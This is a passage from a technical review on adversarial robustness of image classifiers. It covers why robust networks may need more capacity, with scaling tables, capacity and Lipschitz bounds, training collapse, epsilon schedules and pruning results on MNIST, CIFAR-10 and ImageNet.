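| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 33.0% | 42.3% |
| Three times deeper | 73.9% | 39.4% | 46.0% |
| Four times wider | 73.6% | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| Larger images (380 pixels) | 71.6% | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| All three changes | 78.2% | 46.3% | 51.2% |

With ReLU, no single enlargement matched the small SiLU network, so Xie and colleagues concluded that scaling seems less effective than a smooth activation function. Their conclusion holds for one change at a time, but the ReLU network with all three changes beat the small SiLU network by 4 points.

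The gains from SiLU and from extra depth overlap. SiLU added 9.3 points to the ResNet-50 and 4.9 to the largest network, and tripling the depth added 6.4 points with ReLU but only 3.7 with SiLU. Some of the gain from extra depth in a ReLU network therefore comes from compensating for poor gradients. Most of the 3.7 points came by 101 layers, where the SiLU network already had 45.5%.

Xie and colleagues suggested that larger images help robustness because they give the attacker more pixels to change, which makes the training attacks stronger, and because they let the network learn better features.

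Their largest networks were EfficientNets, which grow in depth, width and image resolution together. From B0, the smallest, to B7, robust accuracy rose from 37.6% to 57.0% and clean accuracy from 65.1% to 79.8%. The still larger L1 added only 1.0 point of robust accuracy. With longer training and more regularization, L1 reached 58.6% robust accuracy and 82.2% clean accuracy.

L1 scored 84.1% on clean images after standard training, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 for the ResNet-50. The clearest benefit of a larger network at ε = 4 may therefore be that it loses less clean accuracy, as was the case for the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

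### Where size stands now

Recent work on ImageNet mostly uses ε = 4 and AutoAttack, and the strongest networks include vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks that other researchers had trained against 3-step PGD, including the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L.

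| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Swin-L has 4.4 times as many parameters as the ResNet-101, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 20.1 points higher, or about 9 points per doubling of parameters. In the controlled series with SiLU, also at ε = 4, each doubling of depth added about 2.3 points, so size is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, while the other three models trained for 300 passes through the data with stronger augmentation, meaning more heavily altered copies of the training images.

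The figures come from 1,000 validation images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 2.2-point difference between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are almost the same size, could be due to chance. Longer PGD also overestimates robustness most for the smallest network. AutoAttack lowered the ResNet-101's accuracy by a further 4.3 points, but lowered that of each of the two largest networks by only 1.6.

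Changing the training recipe can shift the robust accuracy of a fixed-size transformer by as much as that whole range. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a ViT-B scored 28.8% under AutoAttack after 10 passes of adversarial training, and changes to the training procedure raised this to 34.6%. The ViT-B/16 in the table, trained for 300 passes, scored 49.7%. The same changes to the procedure added only 0.7 points to a Swin-B that started from 37.9%, so a recipe that helps one design may do little for another.

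Network design also affects robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a small stack of convolutions. This greatly improved robustness to types of perturbation not used in training, in all three architectures tested. Initializing from a strong network trained in the standard way, using heavy augmentation, and training for longer raised robustness further.

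The RobustBench leaderboard covers a wider range of models but does not isolate the effect of size either. According to *VanillaBench*, its ImageNet models range from about 26% to 64% accuracy under AutoAttack and average 73.1% on clean images, but they differ in design, training data and schedule as well as size. The best estimates of how much depth alone contributes on ImageNet therefore still come from 2019 and 2020. On CIFAR-10, researchers have since fitted scaling laws that separate the effect of size from those of data and compute.

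Adversarially trained models still typically lose more clean accuracy than the small amount Xie and colleagues reported for EfficientNet-L1. *VanillaBench* compares each model with published results for the same architecture after standard training and finds an average loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet, although one model is slightly more accurate than its counterpart. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about 10 points for its transformers.

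## Why would a robust classifier need more capacity?

Mądry and colleagues illustrated their argument about capacity with a drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of points. A square around each point shows the changes that the perturbation budget allows, and the line cuts through some of these squares. The drawing has no coordinates, but three imaginary images with two pixel values each are enough to make the argument exact.

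### Three points and their squares

Suppose class A has images at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and class B has one at (2, 0). The line y = 0.5 classifies all three correctly. A budget of ε turns each point into a square with sides of 2ε, and a robust classifier has to give every point in a square the same label.

At ε = 0.4, the squares of class A extend down to y = 0.6 and the square of class B extends up to y = 0.4, so the line y = 0.5 still separates them.

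At ε = 0.6, the squares of class A reach down to 0.4 and the square of class B reaches up to 0.6, so the line cuts all three. The squares still don't overlap, because they cover x from −0.6 to 0.6, from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 3.4 to 4.6, but no line can separate the two classes. The points (0, 0.4) and (4, 0.4) lie in class A's squares, and any line that leaves both on one side also leaves their midpoint, (2, 0.4), on that side, even though the midpoint lies in class B's square.

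The bent boundary y = 1 − 0.5|x − 2| does separate the two classes. It is lowest over class B's square at the two sides, x = 1.4 and x = 2.6, where its height of 0.7 is still above the square's top at 0.6. It is highest under class A's left square at x = 0.6, where its height of 0.3 is still below the square's bottom at 0.4. The right square is a mirror image of the left one, so the boundary passes below it too.

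A network with one hidden layer can draw this boundary with two ReLU units:

$$s(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 0.5x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y + 0.5x - 2)$$

The score s is at least 0.1 everywhere in class A's squares and 0 everywhere in class B's. At the corner (0.6, 0.4), for example, the units give 0.1 and 0. One unit would not be enough, because the score would depend on a single weighted sum of x and y, so the boundary would be a straight line. The two-unit network has nine adjustable numbers, compared with three for the line (two weights and a threshold).

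Extra capacity helps only for some perturbation budgets ε. Up to ε = 0.5, a straight line is enough. From ε = 1, the squares touch or overlap, so no classifier of any size can be robust. Between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, two units are enough, but the sides of the bent boundary need a slope greater than (2ε − 1)/(2 − 2ε), which rises from 0.25 at ε = 0.6 to 4 at ε = 0.9.

Whether a line is enough depends on the positions of the points as well as the budget. If class B's image were at (2, −3), a line would separate the squares at every budget for which they don't touch. The example therefore proves that robustness can require more capacity, but it doesn't show whether this is true for photographs.

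### Fitting regions instead of points

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved a general version using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can produce all eight labellings of the three points above, but cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points.

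Their theorem concerns n training points, each with d values and one of two labels. The points lie more than 2δ apart, so balls of radius δ around them never overlap. A family of classifiers fits n points plainly if, for every such placement and labelling, some member of the family labels every point correctly. It fits them robustly if there is always a member that gives the correct label throughout every ball.

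- For plain fitting, a VC dimension of order n log n is enough, and a four-layer network with a number of parameters proportional to n achieves it.
- For robust fitting, the VC dimension must be at least of order nd.

A tiny cluster of d points shows where the factor d comes from. If the points are in general position, a flat boundary can split them in any way. The surface of a ball is almost flat at close range, so two separate balls can cover the two parts of any such split. A family of classifiers that can give any two separate balls any labels can therefore label the d points in every way. A family that can do this for n balls can label n/2 clusters at once, or about nd/2 points.

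For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, n log n is about 660,000 and nd is about 47 million. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so the ratio of about 70 between them is only a rough guide.

The number of parameters this requires depends on depth. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with H layers and W parameters is at most of order HW log W, so at a fixed depth W has to grow almost in proportion to nd. Deep networks may need far fewer parameters. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) gives a lower bound of order √(nd) for robust fitting and shows that order nd is enough. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) states that about √n parameters are enough for plain fitting. On MNIST, √(nd) is about 6,900 and √n is about 245. The small networks in such proofs are constructed by hand, and training is not guaranteed to find them.

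*The Cost of Robustness* also shows that when the radius of the balls is small compared with the distance between classes, robust fitting needs no more parameters than plain fitting, up to the precision of the bounds. The requirement grows with the radius. The three points above follow the same pattern, since a line is enough up to ε = 0.5.

The weak point of Gao and colleagues' argument is that the family must handle every placement of the data points and every labelling, including random ones. A real dataset has one labelling, and images that look alike usually share a label, so it may need much less capacity than the theorem requires.

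### Tasks with a simple fragile rule

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks whose labels follow a definite rule instead of being arbitrary. He wanted to separate the need for capacity from two other explanations of poor robustness: that robust learning needs more examples, or that it needs more computing time.

In his first task, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input has n values, each of which equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear, and one of them outputs the sign of the values' sum. With 10,000 values, the sum averages 200 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is right about 97.7% of the time. Random noise of up to 0.5 on each value hardly affects it, because the noise mostly cancels out.

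An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the total by 5,000. Choosing other weights does not help, because for each unit of absolute weight, the true signal adds at most 0.02 to the score on average, while the attack subtracts 0.5.

A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs, because a change of at most 0.5 never alters the sign of a value. Rounding a value v takes two ReLU units:

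$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2v + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2v - 1) - 1$$

This equals 1 when v is at least 0.5 and −1 when v is at most −0.5. The robust classifier therefore needs 20,000 more units than the linear one, though a convolutional network could reuse the same few weights for all of them.

Nakkiran acknowledged that this may be unsatisfying, since the complex classifier only cleans up its input before applying the simple rule. His second task avoids this problem. The input contains a string of bits z, and the label is g(z), where no program can predict g noticeably better than chance without running for a time exponential in the number of bits. The input also contains a value that is ε if the label is 1 and 0 if it is 0. A classifier that reads only this value is always right on clean inputs. An attacker with budget ε can erase it, and the classifier then has to compute g. Robust classification is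 possible here, but it is exponentially more complex than ordinary classification.

These constructions show that robust classification can require more capacity even with unlimited training data. They are not evidence that the same is true for photographs, and Nakkiran thought a function as hard as g was unlikely to appear in nature. He suggested that a function hard only for networks of a certain size would be a more realistic substitute.

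The first task reproduces the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that researchers see in practice. Among linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, those that use more of the input values are more accurate on clean inputs but less accurate under attack. The rounding classifier avoids this trade-off, so the trade-off comes from the limits of the simple classifiers, not from the task. On that view, larger networks should lose less clean accuracy in adversarial training, as the wide CIFAR-10 network did.

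### The number of parameters that smoothness requires

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the distance its input moved. If an image's score is m away from the decision boundary and the Lipschitz constant is L, an attacker must move the image by at least m/L to change the answer. A small constant therefore guarantees some robustness.

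Their theorem has three main premises. The function f belongs to a family with p parameters of bounded size, and its output changes smoothly when they change. The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function of the input stays close to its average for nearly all inputs. Finally, the labels contain some randomness, with variance σ². Then, with high probability, every f in the family satisfies

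$$E(f) \le \sigma^2-\tau \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

where E(f) is the average squared difference between the function's outputs and the labels of the n training images, τ is how far E(f) lies below the noise level, and the symbol Ω̃ hides constants and logarithms. A function that fits the training data this closely with a moderate Lipschitz constant needs about nd parameters. Plain fitting needs only about n.

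The proof is based on how many functions a family must contain for one of them to be likely to fit the data. By isoperimetry, a single function with Lipschitz constant L has nearly constant output. If the labels are +1 or −1 at random, the function therefore matches both kinds of label at one random input with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²). For n independent images, this becomes exp(−nd/L²). The chance that a family of N functions contains one that fits is at most N times that. A family with p parameters behaves like roughly exp(p) separate functions, so p must be at least about nd/L².

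The bound is nearly the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to store every training image with its label, and the classifier can then put a smooth bump of the right height on each image.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they called highly speculative. For d, they used an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of all 784 pixels, because images of digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. This gives nd between about 1 and 10 million. In the experiments, networks began to learn at about 200,000 parameters and were still improving slightly at about 3 million. The older rule of thumb, one parameter per training image, gives a figure in the tens of thousands.

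The next table works out √(nd/p) for three of these networks, counting only the weights of the largest layer.

| Width | Parameters | d = 15 | d = 150 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,544 | 8.5 | 26.8 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 200,704 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| 16 | 3.2 million | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

The formula leaves out constants, so the absolute values mean little. The ratios are more informative and do not depend on d. Doubling the width halves the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. This gradual change fits the slow gains beyond width 4 better than it fits the sudden failure of the narrower networks.

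The law also concerns training error and Euclidean distance, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on test images with a limit on the change to each pixel. The law applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. The MNIST networks arguably meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 network of moderate width correctly classifies only about half of its training images under attack. Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training before the error falls to the noise level would avoid the law's conclusion.

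Using their law of robustness, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust ImageNet models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks then in use had 100 million to 1 billion. The estimate multiplies the number of training images, taken as 14 million, by an effective dimension of about 2,000. Robustness experiments use the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has about a tenth as many images and so lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion. They also cite another estimate of the effective dimension, about 40, which would lower the requirement for the 1,000-class version to about 50 million parameters, fewer than many existing networks have. The law therefore cannot yet determine how large a robust ImageNet network should be.

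For a network with D layers the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which at face value favours using parameters for depth instead of width. Bubeck and Sellke did not emphasize this, because the advantage of depth almost disappears if the weights in each layer keep the whole network from amplifying its input too much.

Later theorems have removed some of the restrictions:

- *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) drops the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the limit is necessary from three layers on.
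- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) carries the law from regression to classification. With far fewer than nd parameters, a classifier that fits its training data has either a large Lipschitz constant or weak confidence in its answers.
- *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's list of scores, as well as other kinds of input distribution.

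Isoperimetry remains the hardest premise to check for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does without it, but the result can be much weaker. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes one of the 2022 paper's bounds, for general bounded data, as growing like n^(1/d). For MNIST, with n = 60,000 images and d = 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

### Counting the weights needed to memorise attacked images

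Theorems with hidden constants cannot give the number of weights that a particular dataset needs. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, tried to measure it on MNIST. They started from a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, which has about 50,800 weights and can memorise the training set. They fixed randomly chosen weights at zero and trained the rest, using binary search to find the smallest number of remaining weights that reached a given training accuracy. They repeated this for several accuracy targets and several attacks, with and without ReLU.

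In experiments by Wang and colleagues, networks always needed more weights to classify attacked images than clean ones. The results were published as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state. They attribute the difference to irrelevant information that the attack adds and the network has to learn to ignore. Consistent with this, the average MNIST image compressed to 431 bytes when clean and 504 bytes after an FGSM attack.

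This supports the capacity argument only indirectly. Memorising one attacked version of each image is much easier than resisting every perturbation in the budget, and a network that does so may still fail against a fresh attack. Images with added random noise are also harder to compress and might need more weights to memorise. Wang and colleagues described no comparison with noise of the same size, which would have shown whether the attack itself mattered.

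### Are real classes far enough apart?

Robustness might need more capacity for the reasons above, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether image datasets are really so difficult. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class, defined as the largest difference in any one pixel value. If the smallest such distance is more than 2ε, the squares around images from different classes do not overlap.

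The next table compares their distances, on the 0 to 1 scale, with budgets common in experiments. For MNIST and ImageNet, it uses the larger budgets from the capacity experiments (0.3 and 16/255) instead of those Yang and colleagues considered (0.1 and 0.005). SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses only some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Largest budget without overlap | Budget used | Share of the largest |
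|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 29% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 66% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 70% |

The squares do not overlap in any of the datasets once a few duplicate or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. MNIST comes closest to overlapping. If robust fitting gets harder as the budget takes up more of the distance between classes, as *The Cost of Robustness* found, small networks should have more difficulty on MNIST at 0.3 than on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The experiments of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with this, but the comparison is loose because the table depends on the single closest pair of images in each dataset.

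Yang and colleagues then proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. An image of a cat scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. An attacker who moves the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so "cat" stays below 1 and every other class stays above 1. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on such data comes from training methods and is not inherent.

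This is a good objection to the claim that robust classifiers cannot exist, but a weaker one to the claim that they must be large. A classifier that works by distances has to store the images it measures distances to, which for the CIFAR-10 training set means 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million numbers. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues has 46 million parameters. As a proof of concept, Yang and colleagues built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, but the theorem puts no limit on their size.

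Their measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. They pointed out that a larger sample may contain images from different classes that are closer together, although such pairs seem too rare to appear in the test sets.

### Larger networks as better approximations

The gain from size can be explained more simply, without complicated boundaries. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) assumed that the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label and so has the lowest possible error, never changes its answer within the perturbation budget of any image. Under this margin condition, they proved that a classifier which minimises clean error plus the added error under attack is itself Bayes optimal, provided that the search covers all possible classifiers.

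In that case, standard and adversarial training have the same target, and a larger network can get closer to it. This would explain why larger networks resist attacks somewhat better even after standard training, and why they lose less clean accuracy under adversarial training. Suggala and colleagues reproduced both effects on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with small perturbations.

They also tested the margin condition on artificial data with two classes in two separate squares. The labels were 30% random, so no classifier could have an error below 30%. Adversarial training of a linear classifier reached that minimum for every perturbation budget up to 1, the range where the condition holds, but could do worse at larger budgets. They considered it an open question whether the condition holds for real images. The distances Yang and colleagues measured a year later suggest that it roughly holds at the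 usual budgets.

Getting closer to the Bayes optimal classifier cannot be the whole explanation, because a classifier can have nearly the lowest possible clean error and still be fragile. Suggala and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier that puts tiny weights on many irrelevant input values. Its clean error is within 2 percentage points of the minimum, but a small perturbation fools it at least 95% of the time. They also showed that when the data occupy only part of the input space, several classifiers can share the lowest clean error but differ greatly in robustness, and standard training does not favor the robust one. Similarly, standard training made the wide CIFAR-10 network very accurate on clean images but left it almost defenceless against PGD.

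### Training images and new images

Most of these bounds concern fitting the training images, not labeling new ones. Gao and colleagues observed that extra capacity lowers the training loss but has much less effect on robustness to attacks on new images, and they considered the extent of its influence unsettled.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* extends the theory to new images and finds a larger capacity requirement. For some data distributions, low robust error on new images requires a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension d, even if a linear classifier could separate the two classes. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension k, the number is exponential in k. The paper conjectures that low robust accuracy on test images is caused by limited expressive power, not by a flaw in training algorithms.

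These are worst cases, and ordinary images may be much easier. The conjecture is also hard to test, because the exponents contain unknown constants. With k = 10, close to published estimates for MNIST, exp(k) is about 22,000, but a constant of 2 in the exponent would raise it to about 485 million.

According to *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025), if fitting a training set robustly is much harder than fitting it without robustness, the network's robust accuracy on new data has an upper limit, which may be low. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes poor robustness to the difficulty of learning classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

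Ding and colleagues' widest CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on most of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. A lower bound on the parameters needed to fit the training data cannot explain results like this.

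## Do small networks fail because of what they can represent or how they are trained?

Capacity bounds concern the smallest network that could be robust, while the experiments found the smallest network that PGD training could make robust. The narrowest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues predicted one digit for every image. Perhaps no setting of their weights gives a robust classifier, or perhaps such settings exist but gradient descent from a random start does not reach them.

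What a network can represent depends only on its design, so changing the random seed, optimiser or training schedule should not help if representation is the obstacle. Some of these changes should work if the obstacle is training. Finding one robust network of the failing size, by any method, shows that networks of that size can represent a robust classifier. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that they cannot, because the search may have been poor.

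### Why training can stop at a constant answer

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the perturbation budget changes the loss as a function of the weights. They illustrated the effect with a classifier that has one weight, θ, and one training image, a single pixel of value 1. Written so that a positive weight gives the right answer, the worst-case loss is

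$$g_\varepsilon(\theta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\theta + \varepsilon|\theta|}\right)$$

When the weight θ is 0, the classifier ignores the image, and the loss is 0.69 at every attack budget ε. At θ = 2, the loss is 0.13 without an attack and 0.37 at ε = 0.6, both lower than at θ = 0. At ε = 1.2 it rises to 0.91, and every non-zero weight gives a higher loss than θ = 0.

This example shows both kinds of failure. At ε = 1.2, no useful classifier of this form exists. At ε = 0.6, one exists, but the slope toward it at θ = 0 is only 0.2, compared with 0.5 without an attack, so training starts out 2.5 times more slowly.

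Liu and colleagues proved that for any linear classifier there is a perturbation size ε above which the lowest worst-case loss comes from zero weights, which give every image the same output. The proof does not cover deep networks, but they usually start with small weights, so they also begin with nearly the same output for every image. In the first 2,000 batches of training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had smaller gradients and moved less from its starting weights when ε was larger.

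Before training, the MNIST network may even have a higher loss under attack than a constant answer would. Across ten random settings of its weights, the average loss was 2.303 on clean images and 2.343 at ε = 0.4. Giving all ten digits equal probability gives a loss of 2.303 at any ε, so an untrained network under attack can lower its loss just by ignoring its input.

Narrow networks can also fail because their ReLU units die, meaning that they output zero for every training image. Adversarial training favours dead units because perturbations do not change their output. If every unit in a layer is dead, the later layers receive the same input for every image, so the network gives the same answer for all of them. The earlier layers receive no gradient, so training cannot repair them.

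A wide layer is much less likely to die completely than a narrow one. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit dies independently with a probability of one half. A layer with 2 filters, like the first layer of the narrowest MNIST network, would die one time in four, and a layer with 32 filters about once in 4 billion. Liu and colleagues wrote that dead layers usually occur in narrow networks at large ε. They reported test error in their width experiment but did not count dead layers, so this explanation of the collapse is plausible but unconfirmed.

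### Raising ε gradually

If a large ε traps the network at the start, training can begin with a small ε and raise it. The network then learns to classify while the gradients are still strong, and its loss is already well below that of a constant prediction when ε reaches its final value.

Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST at ε = 0.4, using the same network widths that Ye and colleagues had used at ε = 0.3. They compared training at a fixed ε with two schedules that raised ε to 0.4, one linearly and one along a cosine curve, and then held it there. Training at widths 2 and 4 failed to converge with ε fixed but succeeded with either schedule. They reported the accuracies for each width only in a plot, but called the small networks' results competitive.

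The comparison used the learning rate that worked best for a fixed ε, so it did not favor the schedules that raise ε gradually. Raising the learning rate gradually instead did not give the same benefit, and at higher rates training sometimes failed to converge. Starting with a small ε therefore seems to matter more than starting with a small learning rate.

For width 16, the paper gives exact figures, converted here from error rates.

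| Test at ε = 0.4 | Fixed ε | Cosine schedule | Linear schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.44% | 98.92% | 98.94% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 91.42% | 93.36% | 93.31% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 89.14% | 91.54% | 91.21% |
| AutoPGD, usual loss, 100 steps | 84.82% | 85.64% | 86.09% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 steps | 80.42% | 83.22% | 82.95% |

The schedules raised accuracy against PGD and Square Attack by 2 to 3 points, even though this network was wide enough to train without them. In the 2017 experiment, PGD training of the width-16 network failed at every budget above 0.3. The same design reached 80% or more at 0.4 without a schedule (first column), so the earlier failure at 0.4 came from how the network was trained.

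Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy by 10 to 11 points more than 50-step PGD did. This suggests some gradient masking, so PGD accuracy figures for small MNIST networks at large budgets are probably too high as well.

A schedule helped less on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. It raised accuracy against 10-step PGD by 1.1 to 1.5 points for a ResNet-18 and by about 0.2 points for a network with the older VGG design. However, the VGG network also gained 3 to 5 points on clean images.

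### Three filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues looked at the weights of their robust MNIST network to see what it had learned. The first layer has 32 filters, but the network used only 3 of them, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight cannot detect an edge or a curve. It only rescales the image, and after the ReLU it computes a threshold on each pixel:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

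Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the output stays at 0. The attacker can lower an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7, which reduces the output from 0.5 to 0.2 but leaves it positive. An ordinary filter that adds up nine pixels with weights of +1 or −1 has no such protection, and the attacker can shift its sum by 2.7.

Two thresholds can also remove the effect of perturbations on ink pixels. The difference ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7) is 0 when x is at most 0.3 and is 0.4 when x is at least 0.7, so perturbing blank or ink pixels by up to ε = 0.3 doesn't change it. The next layer can compute this difference from two copies of the image with different thresholds, much like the rounding step in Nakkiran's first task. Grey pixels remain vulnerable, which fits the finding by Ding and colleagues that blurred digits need wider networks.

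The second layer was also sparse, and its only useful filters were those connected to the three active channels. The output layer's biases, the constants added to each digit's score, were very uneven. Mądry and colleagues suggested that some digits are easier to attack, so the network learns to predict them more cautiously. A second network with different starting weights showed the same features.

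They then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. The thresholds may be necessary for robustness on MNIST, but they are not sufficient, because the later layers must also use the thresholded image in a way that resists attack. The published inspection does not describe the hidden layer, which holds most of the weights.

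This result suggests that the first layer needs very little capacity. The width-2 network that failed under PGD training in Ye and colleagues' experiments has 4 filters in that layer, one more than the wide, robust network used. The wide network's other 29 filters may have helped only during training, by making it more likely that a few filters started with suitable weights.

This sparsity may be specific to MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that a VGG-16 network had fewer near-zero weights after adversarial training than after standard training.

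### Small networks cut from large ones

Ye and colleagues supplied the most direct test, because they produced robust networks of the sizes that had failed. They trained a large network adversarially while pruning it, which means removing weights, until it reached the size of the small one. The method adds a term to the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta - z + u \rVert^2$$

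Here z is a pruned copy of the weights θ that keeps only the filters with the largest weights, and ρ sets how strongly θ is pulled towards z. The procedure alternates between updating θ with a step of PGD training and choosing z again. The term u accumulates the remaining difference between θ and z, so the pull grows until the two match. Because the method removes whole filters, the result is laid out like a narrow network.

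The table compares narrow networks trained from scratch with the most robust pruned network of the same size. Robust accuracy is accuracy against 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 10-step PGD at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Width | Clean, from scratch | Robust, from scratch | Clean, pruned | Robust, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 97.31% | 92.16% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 98.31% | 93.93% |
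| MNIST, LeNet | 4 | 98.15% | 91.38% | 98.87% | 94.77% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 53.30% | 32.41% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 2 | 55.03% | 33.29% | 62.10% | 35.55% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 4 | 65.01% | 36.30% | 70.59% | 37.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 57.16% | 34.40% | 64.52% | 38.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 | 71.16% | 42.45% | 73.36% | 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4 | 77.35% | 44.99% | 78.85% | 47.19% |

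The narrowest MNIST network can therefore be robust. After pruning, it was more robust than the width-4 network trained from scratch. Its accuracy was 92.33% under a second gradient-based attack with a different loss, almost the same as under PGD.

The large network must itself be trainable. Pruning from width 2 to width 1 on MNIST gave 11.35% accuracy because the width-2 network had already collapsed. Starting from a wider network did not always help. The width-1 network pruned from width 16 reached 87.79%, 4.4 points below the one pruned from width 8.

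Pruning after training was less effective. When Ye and colleagues cut an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from width 16 to width 1 and retrained it, it reached 36.18% robust accuracy, compared with 37.99% for pruning during training. Without retraining, almost every such network fell to 10%. Drawing on other experiments, the review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly concludes that compression can preserve robustness if the method takes it into account, while naive compression may reduce it.

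Later pruning methods have also been tested against stronger attacks. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) describes a method that learns an importance score for each weight from the robust training objective, and reports results against AutoAttack as well as PGD.

### Lucky starting weights

Pruning shows that a robust width-1 network exists on MNIST, but not how hard it is to train one from scratch. Ye and colleagues tried to do so with seven weight initialisations and three optimisers, running each of the 21 combinations ten times. In 19 combinations the average accuracy was exactly 11.35%, so presumably all ten runs collapsed in each.

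With the Adam optimiser and Kaiming normal, a common way of drawing the initial weights, one of ten runs succeeded. The ten runs averaged 19.68% accuracy on clean images and 19.02% under attack. If the other nine runs scored 11.35% on both, the successful one must have reached about 94.7% and 88.1%, close to the 96.19% and 87.79% of the network pruned from width 16.

Adam with uniformly drawn starting weights did better still, averaging 78.86% on clean images. Even seven perfect runs and three collapsed ones would average only 73.4%, so at least eight of the ten runs did not collapse to a constant answer. Ye and colleagues concluded that training a small network from scratch is extremely difficult, and that the small networks that did train performed much worse than the pruned ones. Both conclusions rest on averages that mix successful and collapsed runs. The paper's figures suggest that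 the difficulty depends heavily on the starting weights.

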